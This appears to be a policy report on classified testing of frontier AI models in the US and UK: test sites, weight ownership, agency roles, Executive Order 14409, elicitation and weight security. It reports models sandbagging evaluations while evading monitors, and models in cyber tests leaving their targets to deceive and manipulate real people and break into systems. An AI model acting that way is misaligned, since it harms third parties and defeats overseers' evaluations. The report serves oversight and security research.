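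A laboratory learns something about a model's abilities from daily use. If weapons physicists come to depend on o3, it evidently gives some help to people who already know the subject. But the government learns little from this about how much o3 would help a novice, and people using a model for their work seldom record failures against a fixed set of questions. A proper test on Venado would need a team assigned to it and, ideally, a model with reduced safeguards. Los Alamos already has the secure computer, the cleared experts and the weights, so it could probably organise a test quickly if the NNSA asked and OpenAI agreed.

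OpenAI's agreement may be more than a formality. The government owns the building and the machine, and Triad employs the operators, but nothing in the announcements suggests that OpenAI gave up its rights in o3. The announcements also don't describe what the licence allows. A clause limiting the model to agreed uses might rule out a red-team exercise, and one requiring the return of the weights could end the arrangement.

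### Amazon's cloud for nuclear secrets

In a classified commercial cloud, a cloud company owns the computers, so the government doesn't have to buy them. The company ordinarily rents out computing power to many customers at once, but for secret work it sets aside separate data centres, staffs them with cleared employees, and lets in only government users. The government controls the information and decides whether the security is good enough.

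On 30 June 2026, the NNSA announced its first agency-wide commercial cloud for Restricted Data, an environment with Amazon Web Services at the Secret level. The agency called it the first cloud environment to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data. The release doesn't define that phrase, but its plain meaning is that the approval covers the whole agency, so each laboratory or project need not seek its own. The environment is supposed to connect the NNSA's widely separated laboratories, plants and other sites through common tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

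Ownership of the hardware is not entirely clear. The NNSA says it set up the environment "in collaboration with" Amazon. In the same release, Amazon vice-president David Appel refers to "our purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", which suggests that the machines are Amazon's. The release does not specify where they are or whose employees run them.

It also does not mention testing AI models. It says the cloud will house the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission. The cloud could nonetheless settle whether testers may type Restricted Data at all, which the tests of Claude left open. In the new cloud, a weapons expert could type a question containing Secret Restricted Data, read the model's reply and grade it, and a colleague at another laboratory could check the grade.

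The cloud still has two limits. Its authorisation is at the Secret level and some Restricted Data is Top Secret, so the most sensitive design questions would need another system. The people who design and produce nuclear weapons also use this cloud, and a security officer might reasonably object to running a model there with its safeguards off, especially if the test involved cyber attacks. The NNSA could isolate a separate area for such tests, but that area would need its own approval, which would reduce the time saved.

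### Defence networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7

The Defense Department rates clouds on a scale of Impact Levels, which describe how sensitive the information in a cloud may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains the guide that defines them. The numbering skips 1 and 3:

| Impact Level | What the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release, and some that needs only minimal protection |
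| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government restricts |
| 5 | The same, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

These short definitions come from DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* and the later Defense Department edition (DoD, 2025), both of which stop at Level 6. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a semi-official term, and people generally use it for systems above Secret. The public guide once had a section on clouds for information above Secret, but the department deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to DoD's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Outsiders can look up the requirements for a Level 6 cloud in the public guide, but it has none for Level 7.

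An approval applies to a particular cloud service, not to the company that sells it. When officials announce that a company's AI is "approved" for a level, the approval may therefore depend on the cloud that hosts it. A provider at Level 6 can use its own infrastructure or place its service inside another provider's Level 6 cloud, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* by the security consultancy Coalfire. The hardware must be reserved for classified work wherever it is located. A department may therefore use a model owned by one company on computers owned by another.

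On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. Some of these companies develop models, and others mainly supply chips or cloud services. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that the agreements covered Levels 6 and 7 and followed the department's contract dispute with Anthropic. Their announced purpose was "lawful operational use", so they concern the use of models and don't establish a test site. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details that day.

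A defence network could still be a good place to test whether a model can break into military systems, because the people who know those systems work on these networks. It is a poor fit for nuclear tests, because Impact Levels are the Defense Department's scale and a Level 6 approval does not in itself let anyone enter Restricted Data.

### A developer's own accredited rooms

The government could also send its questions to the developer. Private firms have long kept classified information in their own buildings under the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules also apply to the cloud providers at Level 6. A company that needs classified information for a government contract can apply to have its premises and employees cleared. The company then owns or rents the room, buys the computers and pays the staff. The government inspects the security and can withdraw its approval.

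Testing at its own site appeals to a developer because it doesn't have to send a copy of the model's weights elsewhere. Its own engineers can also fix the software when the model crashes, which is harder to arrange at a weapons laboratory. Some of the staff needed are already in place, since OpenAI says it has researchers with security clearances.

Testing in a developer's own secure room looks worse for the government, because its secret questions and the correct answers would sit on machines that belong to the company being tested. Testers could grade on their own laptop and take it away each evening, but the model would still have to read the questions on the company's computer. The room would also shut out some of the people who built the model, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who can't ordinarily get a US clearance. In the documented cases, Claude and o3, the model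 was taken to the secure site. A developer's own room seems better suited to cyber tests, where the government may want to hide only a threshold or a few targets, than to nuclear ones.

### Mjölnir, a laboratory testbed for outsiders

Not all AI testing associated with Livermore is secret. In April 2026 the laboratory and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and research organisations can use it to check AI models they might install in the power system, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

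*CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) describes a platform where users upload a model and run attacks against it. The platform measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, expose sensitive data, or perform worse when part of the system fails. It scores different models in the same way, so a grid operator can compare two products before buying one.

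A utility using Mjölnir wants to know what harm an attacker could do to its model, whereas the NNSA's nuclear red team wanted to know what harm a person could do with Claude's help. The utility chooses and supplies the model, and it needs the result for its own decision. An electricity company without cleared staff couldn't read a classified score, so the platform has to work without classified information. Uploading a model gives the platform a copy, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept for weights it spends heavily on guarding.

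### Who controls a model that has learned secrets?

So far the developer has owned the weights, even when the government held a copy. Ownership is harder to determine if a laboratory trains the model further on its own secret data.

Most classified use of a model doesn't do this. When a scientist at Los Alamos gives o3 a secret document, the model reads it to compose an answer, and its weights stay the same. The document and the conversation need protection, and so does the disk, but a fresh copy of o3 would know nothing about them. Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes the weights themselves. If *W* stands for the original weights and Δ for the changes, the new model is

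*W′* = *W* + Δ.

Suppose OpenAI owns a model's weights, *W*, and a contractor's staff train them further on government data, using a government machine, to produce *W′*. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, so *W′* may be able to recite a classified measurement from that data. If it can, anyone who has the *W′* file can extract the measurement.

Under US law, data on the design of atomic weapons is secret from its creation, so the Energy Department doesn't need to decide that the new file is secret or buy it from OpenAI. Even if OpenAI kept every copyright in the original, it might have no right to receive the trained version, and its uncleared employees could not lawfully look at it. Sending back *W′* would also be technically unwise, because OpenAI has *W* and could subtract it from *W′* to study exactly what the secret training had changed.

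In practice, the Energy Department would control the model file, however a court might one day divide the property. The file's billions of numbers may not be "data on the design" of anything, and training may have left no recoverable secret in them, but a laboratory would have great trouble proving it. Its testers would have to show that no prompt brings out a classified fact, and a thousand failed attempts don't show that the next one will fail. A cautious classification officer would therefore keep the file locked up.

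Engineers can make ownership easier to settle by keeping the changes in a separate file. One common method freezes the original weights and trains only two thin tables of numbers, whose product is Δ. If a block of the model is a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while two tables of 10,000 by 16 hold 320,000, about a third of one per cent as many. The laboratory would own and classify the small file, and OpenAI would still own the large one. If OpenAI withdrew its licence, the government would lose the right to run the model, and the small file, which is expensive to produce, would be useless without it.

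The laboratories avoid that dependence when they train a model of their own. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype called Chandler, after a city in Arizona that insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) describes as a symbolic centre point between them. They used federated learning, which trains one model on data in several places without moving the data. In its standard form, each site trains its own copy on its own data and sends back only the new weights. A central computer averages them, giving more influence to a site with more data, and sends the average out for another round. For three sites with *n* examples each:

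*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

If the sites have 1 million, 2 million and 1 million examples, and their values for a weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the shared model's value is 0.475.

The government owns all three laboratories, yet each holds datasets that are "not easily shareable", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*. Common ownership evidently doesn't determine who may see the data, because the need-to-know rule still applies. Federated learning eases the problem by letting the laboratories train a shared model while each keeps its raw data. But the averaged weights carry some information from each laboratory's data to the other two, so anyone cleared to use the shared model may learn a little from all three collections.

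Chandler is a pilot, and the NNSA intends to go further. Si Hammond, a programme director quoted in Sandia Lab News, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on "our classified datasets". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) sets out a plan to use the laboratory's weapons-testing data to build "frontier-class AI models". The plan is an ambition for which the laboratory is seeking investment. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, many times the number in Venado. A laboratory that trained its own frontier model would control the building, the machine and the model, but it would also be testing its own product.

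### The sites compared

The entries for weights in this table apply to models that nobody has trained further on classified data. Where the owners have published no details, the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Type of site | Land and building | Computer | Operating staff | Model weights | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory supercomputer, such as Venado | Government | Government | Contractor, such as Triad | Developer owns them; laboratory holds a copy | Energy Department controls them |
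| Classified commercial cloud | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company; unstated for the NNSA's new cloud | Usually the cloud company's cleared staff | Developer owns them; a copy sits in the cloud | Agency that runs the test |
| Defence network at Impact Level 6 or 7 | Government or cloud company | Government or cloud company | Military, contractor or cloud staff | Developer owns them; a copy sits on the network | Defense Department |
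| Developer's own accredited room | Developer, as owner or tenant | Developer | Developer's cleared staff | Developer owns and holds them | Agency that supplied the secrets |
| Mjölnir, for comparison (no classified information) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished; Livermore helped develop the platform | Whoever uploads the model, or its supplier | Available to the user |

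## Which agencies run classified tests, and how does a test proceed?

Developers usually deal with CAISI first. The Commerce Secretary has made it the industry's main US government contact for testing commercial AI, and five developers have signed agreements with it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

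The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its release. The original two did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. CAISI renegotiated them in 2026 to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

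CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Nextgov reported that CAISI would test the three new signatories' models in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST's wording is safer to rely on, since an agreement can allow a test that never happens. At least one evaluation needed no secrecy. CAISI tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, and announced that the model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

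### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI specialises in measurement and has no nuclear secrets or attack tools of its own, so it depends on other agencies for the most sensitive questions. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to work with them. When the Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members came from the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from these agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

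The taskforce should save a developer from negotiating with each agency separately. In a classified test, CAISI could provide the agreement and the testing method, and the NNSA or the NSA could provide the secret questions, the cleared staff and the room. NIST has not described a joint classified test, so this division of labour is inferred from what each agency has.

CAISI's position in the government is changing. In October 2026 a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed an account that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later, two former officials described an informal version of this arrangement to the Associated Press. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the resulting article,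 also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Nuclear tests at the NNSA, cyber tests at the NSA

The NNSA is the only US agency with a publicly described programme for red teaming a commercial model (Claude) in a classified environment. NSM-25, which assigned this work to the Energy Department, is no longer in force, but no other agency could easily take over the work while the department controls Restricted Data.

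The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the networks that carry US military and intelligence secrets. Its staff therefore know how attackers break into well-defended systems, and a cyber test has to measure whether a model can do the same. Before the June 2026 order, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. The order gave the central decision to the NSA.

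NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or pointing the model at classified networks to find their weaknesses. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

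The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has tested US military defences with Mythos and evaluated how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model that does well on that evaluation is more useful to the NSA but also more dangerous if stolen, so the same results could help the agency judge both its usefulness and its danger.

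### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government. The order assigned this work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and required them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body.

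The first part of Section 3 covers the classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Officials must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model exceeds it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. The Commerce Department is not on that list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's having a large part in setting the standard while also applying it.

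Under the second part, developers may ask the government whether a model under development would be covered. If it would, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may also help choose those partners. Press accounts often confuse this early release with the general release. If a company gives trusted partners the model a month before selling it to the public, the government could have access two months before the public does.

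An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and said he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

Developers cannot avoid the label by refusing access. If a developer refused to cooperate, the NSA could still test the version on sale, though the safeguards would probably make the model look weaker than it is. On the day of the signing, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that the NSA applies a classified benchmark that a developer can neither see nor contest.

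The last part of Section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or compulsory approval before release, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later in June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Participation is legally voluntary, but a company that has seen these two episodes may not feel entirely free to decline.

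Senator Warner's bill, S.5061, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the text with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*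 (2026).

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and present national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The order bases coverage on a classified threshold of cyber capability. The two are compatible if companies use the loose description to judge whether to come forward and the NSA then applies the classified threshold. This is a guess, and the framework may instead have widened the definition beyond cyber. The difference matters for the NNSA because a model that was good at bomb design but poor at hacking would not reach a purely cyber threshold.

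The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The government can test these models after publication without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. But under the exclusion it loses the chance to test them before release, which matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

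During the 30 days, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff, who often use a new model internally for weeks before its release. It could equally mean government staff, which would fit the order's requirements on insider risk. If Nolan is right, a developer would lose much of its access to its best model for up to a month, which is a considerable drawback to taking part.

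No official list of participants exists. The best evidence that the scheme is working in some form comes from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's review of the model a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the US government was also among a small group of testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities. Neither report shows that the NSA ran its classified benchmark on Astra or labelled it a covered model. The "Critical" cyber rating announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes from the company's own safety rules.

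The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A legal non-profit had already sued to obtain its text and the names of the participating companies, as described in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

### One model, step by step

No agency has published a full account of a classified test. The sequence below follows a hypothetical new model through a cyber test under the order. The table shows which steps are documented and which are inferred from unclassified testing and from the delivery of o3 to Los Alamos.

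| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer may ask whether its model is covered | Who handles the request |
| Delivery | Access for up to 30 days, with conditions | How the weights travel |
| Loading | High-security storage and access logs, from press reports | Installation and checks |
| Tasks | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities | What the tasks are |
| Drawing out full ability | Developers often give CAISI reduced-safeguard models | That the NSA gets them too, and the methods it uses |
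| Scoring | Nothing | Everything |
| Decision | The NSA director decides, after consultation | How close cases are handled |
| Telling the developer | Assessments are shared "as appropriate" | What that includes |

The developer first tells the government about a model it is still building. It may go through CAISI, the industry's contact point, or straight to the NSA. The two sides agree on terms covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model. They also have to choose which version to test, and officials have asked for one as close to release as possible.

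The order offers 30 days of access to covered models, so the NSA director would seem to need to decide whether a model is covered before access begins. But a reliable decision requires access. The developer could solve this by providing the model during the first inquiry, though it is not public whether that period would count towards the 30 days.

A test with secret tasks can't use a connection to the developer's ordinary servers, so the developer next sends the weights to a classified cloud or has somebody carry them to the site, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. The receiving staff would then compute a cryptographic hash, a short string derived from the whole file. If it matches the developer's string, they have the right file and nothing changed on the way.

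Loading a large model means dividing it among several chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Engineers then have to install the software that divides the work between the chips. A sensible team would next run some public test questions and compare the scores with the developer's. If the developer reported 80% and the new installation scored 60%, the installation would probably be faulty, and the team could not rely on any classified results until someone fixed it.

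As in public tests, a model in a classified cyber test probably has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and use that access to move through a practice network. The classified versions could include flaws unknown to the manufacturer or a replica of a military network. On nuclear topics, weapons experts would instead question the model and press it on its answers, as the NNSA's staff did with Claude.

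### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because it refused, misunderstood the instructions or had poor tools. A thief with the weights would have months to fix the latter problems, so testers want to fix as many of them as they can. Evaluators call this work elicitation.

The simplest method is to try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on one attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

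1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 5%, one attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can easily retry cares about the 40%. Testers can also give the model better software for running commands and keeping notes, or add an expert's hint when it gets stuck. They may train it further on solved examples, though training on secret tasks would create a classified version of the weights.

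All this uses up the 30 days. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, each attempt takes two hours, and the testers want ten attempts at each task. That makes 4,000 hours of running time, or 80 hours if the site can run 50 attempts at once. Running the whole set with five different arrangements of tools and hints takes 400 hours, nearly 17 days. That leaves 13 days for installation, checks, grading and the consultation before the director's decision.

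A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's monitors. This is not evidence that Astra would underperform without such instructions, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. But the finding does weaken one safeguard, because testers cannot be sure that reading a model's written reasoning would reveal deliberate underperformance.

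### The score, the decision and the reply

Testers can grade a cyber task automatically by hiding a string of characters in the target system and checking whether the model returns it. Experts have to judge the answers to nuclear questions, and two experts may disagree.

The score then has to be compared with the threshold. Nobody outside knows whether the threshold is a single number, but suppose it is a 55% success rate and the model solves 60% of 200 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, the standard error is

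√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

and the 95% range runs from about 53% to 67%. The threshold lies inside that range, so a different set of 200 tasks could easily have produced the opposite verdict. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many tasks, more than the 30 days would comfortably allow. The director's judgement, and the consultation before it, must therefore matter a great deal in close cases.

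A "covered" verdict means that the government wants early access to the model and a say in choosing the trusted partners. It doesn't forbid the release, and the order itself sets no penalty for a developer that releases the model before the verdict.

The developer probably hears at least whether its model is covered, since the next steps depend on that. It may also hear that the model was strong at one kind of attack, without seeing the tasks. Engineers would much prefer a transcript of each success, because they could use it to train the model to refuse, but a transcript might reveal the NSA's secret tasks. Cleared employees could read more, but they might not be allowed to tell their colleagues why a change was necessary. Information flows more easily from the developer to the government. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions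 about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

### What a closed system leaves out

A model inside an air-gapped system can't search the web, download software or contact an outside service. Many products on sale do these things routinely, so a closed test may miss part of what they can do. For example, a model that completes each step of a ten-step task 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If two of the steps depend on a manual that exists only online, and the success rate on those steps drops to 50% without it, the same model finishes the task about 11% of the time.

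Testers can copy manuals and software libraries into the closed system beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the model will need. They could also run similar, harmless tasks outside the system, once with internet access and once without, and use the difference in scores to roughly correct the classified score. This correction is reliable only to the extent that the harmless tasks resemble the classified ones.

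Isolation also prevents the model from looking up a published solution or reaching real targets by accident. Nolan reports that when the company Irregular was testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and it broke into another company's systems.

Voluntary guidance that CAISI, CISA and the NSA issued in October 2026 describes a compromise for tests outside an air gap. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises operators to run an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) on single-use machines and let it reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. The guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The advice to limit an agent's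 reach also applies inside a secure facility, where other machines may share the network.

The copy of a model in a closed system also becomes outdated. Developers keep training the model until shortly before release and then improve the software around it, but the delivered copy does not change. At Los Alamos, scientists were still working with o3 after OpenAI had released GPT-5. For tests before release, the request for near-final versions reduces this problem. But test results from the delivered copy are weaker evidence about a product that has since gained new tools, and the order does not require a second test.

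Repairs are slow as well. If a model crashes on a commercial server, the developer's engineers can read the error log and install a fix the same day. In a classified system, the log may contain fragments of secret questions, so the site's staff must remove them before an uncleared engineer can see it. Security staff then have to check the fix before someone carries it in. If each repair takes five days, three faults use up half of the 30-day window. The site also lacks the developer's monitoring unless it installs it. OpenAI says it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning. A government site that wanted the same protection would need the monitoring software and people who understand its alerts.

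### The British arrangement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025, when the government said it would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Like CAISI, AISI relies on developers to provide unreleased models voluntarily. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

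American and British intelligence agencies seem to get access to models by different routes. In April 2026 the NSA was among the organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview, while its British counterparts have said they have access to the model through AISI, a civilian testing body, according to Axios. British agencies may also get models directly, since OpenAI began briefings that month to vet members of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The number of AISI tests run inside classified systems is not public.

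AISI has publicly described a test that went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for cyber evaluations and deliberately turned off important safety classifiers. According to Nolan, the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. AISI attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is much more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's researchers did not fully understand why the models had left the intended targets, and the institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

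A closed system would have protected those people, but it would also have hidden the behaviour, because an air-gapped network contains no real strangers to deceive. Testers could add simulated people, but a capable model might detect the simulation and behave differently. AISI therefore learned something that the NSA's benchmark might miss if it runs entirely offline, and the public learned it within weeks.

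Britain's early access depends on American companies, and so increasingly on Washington. Axios's sources on the US framework could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If AISI does not qualify, it may have to wait until the American review is over, and a directive like June's, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two strongest models, could leave it with nothing to test.

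## How are the weights protected inside a classified facility?

A developer that sends its weights to a government site creates a second place from which thieves could take them. The weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent for a thief to run it on each thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). It also notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

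### How a site could lose a copy

Attackers may try to steal the weights by breaking in over a network. State-backed groups are the hardest to catch, and RAND found that most stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. An air gap removes the direct network route, so attackers who want to copy the weights from a classified site will usually need an insider, tampered equipment or somebody's mistake.

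Insiders are already past the guards, and an outsider can gain the same access by blackmailing a system administrator or stealing a password. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, who disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Equipment can be compromised before it reaches the facility. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could build in a backdoor that bypasses every later safeguard. There are also cheaper methods, such as an ordinary-looking charging cable with a tiny wireless computer hidden in the plug, which security testers can buy.

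Staff can expose the weights by accident. For example, a technician might copy them to a spare drive while fixing a fault, forget to wipe it, and leave it in a drawer, outside the protections around the main copy. RAND warned that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy, however good the rest of the system is.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale rates a system by the strongest attacker it could withstand:

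| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; staff track the copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
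| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation equivalent to 1,000 specialists, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5 than SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

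RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore useful for comparing precautions but less reliable for predicting which attackers would get in.

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Several groups have since worked on it, including the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit formed in March 2025. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard a year later. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and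 chips.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents an SL5 design for data centres that run finished models, and concludes that one could be built today with proven technology. This doesn't quite contradict the 2024 report, which also covered companies that train models and serve the public over the internet. The new design relies on limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND says make it unsuitable for general use. Classified test sites already have limited connections and restricted access, so they could adopt much of the design, although fixed software would be awkward for testers. The design has not yet been built, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

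The know-how behind a model is also worth protecting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to this know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A government site that runs a model needs software that matches the model's internal design, so the site's engineers may learn some of the developer's technical secrets and could carry them out in their heads.

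Few organisations say publicly which level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. Anthropic has used its own scale. Its ASL-3 security standard, also activated in May 2025, left state programmes that specifically targeted the company out of scope, which puts it short of SL5.

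US agencies describe their sites by accreditations, which don't translate easily into RAND's security levels. Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence is one item on RAND's SL5 list, so a site could have it and lack the others. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build a complete SL5 standard by adding requirements to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for Secret clouds. A classified site may therefore vet its staff much better than a developer does but be no better at stopping a vetted administrator from copying a file.

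### How long does it take to copy a model?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte. The time needed to send it over a link, in seconds, is

8 × *N* × *b* ÷ *r*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes for each one, *r* is the speed of the link in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits.

| Speed of the link | Time to send one terabyte |
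|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |

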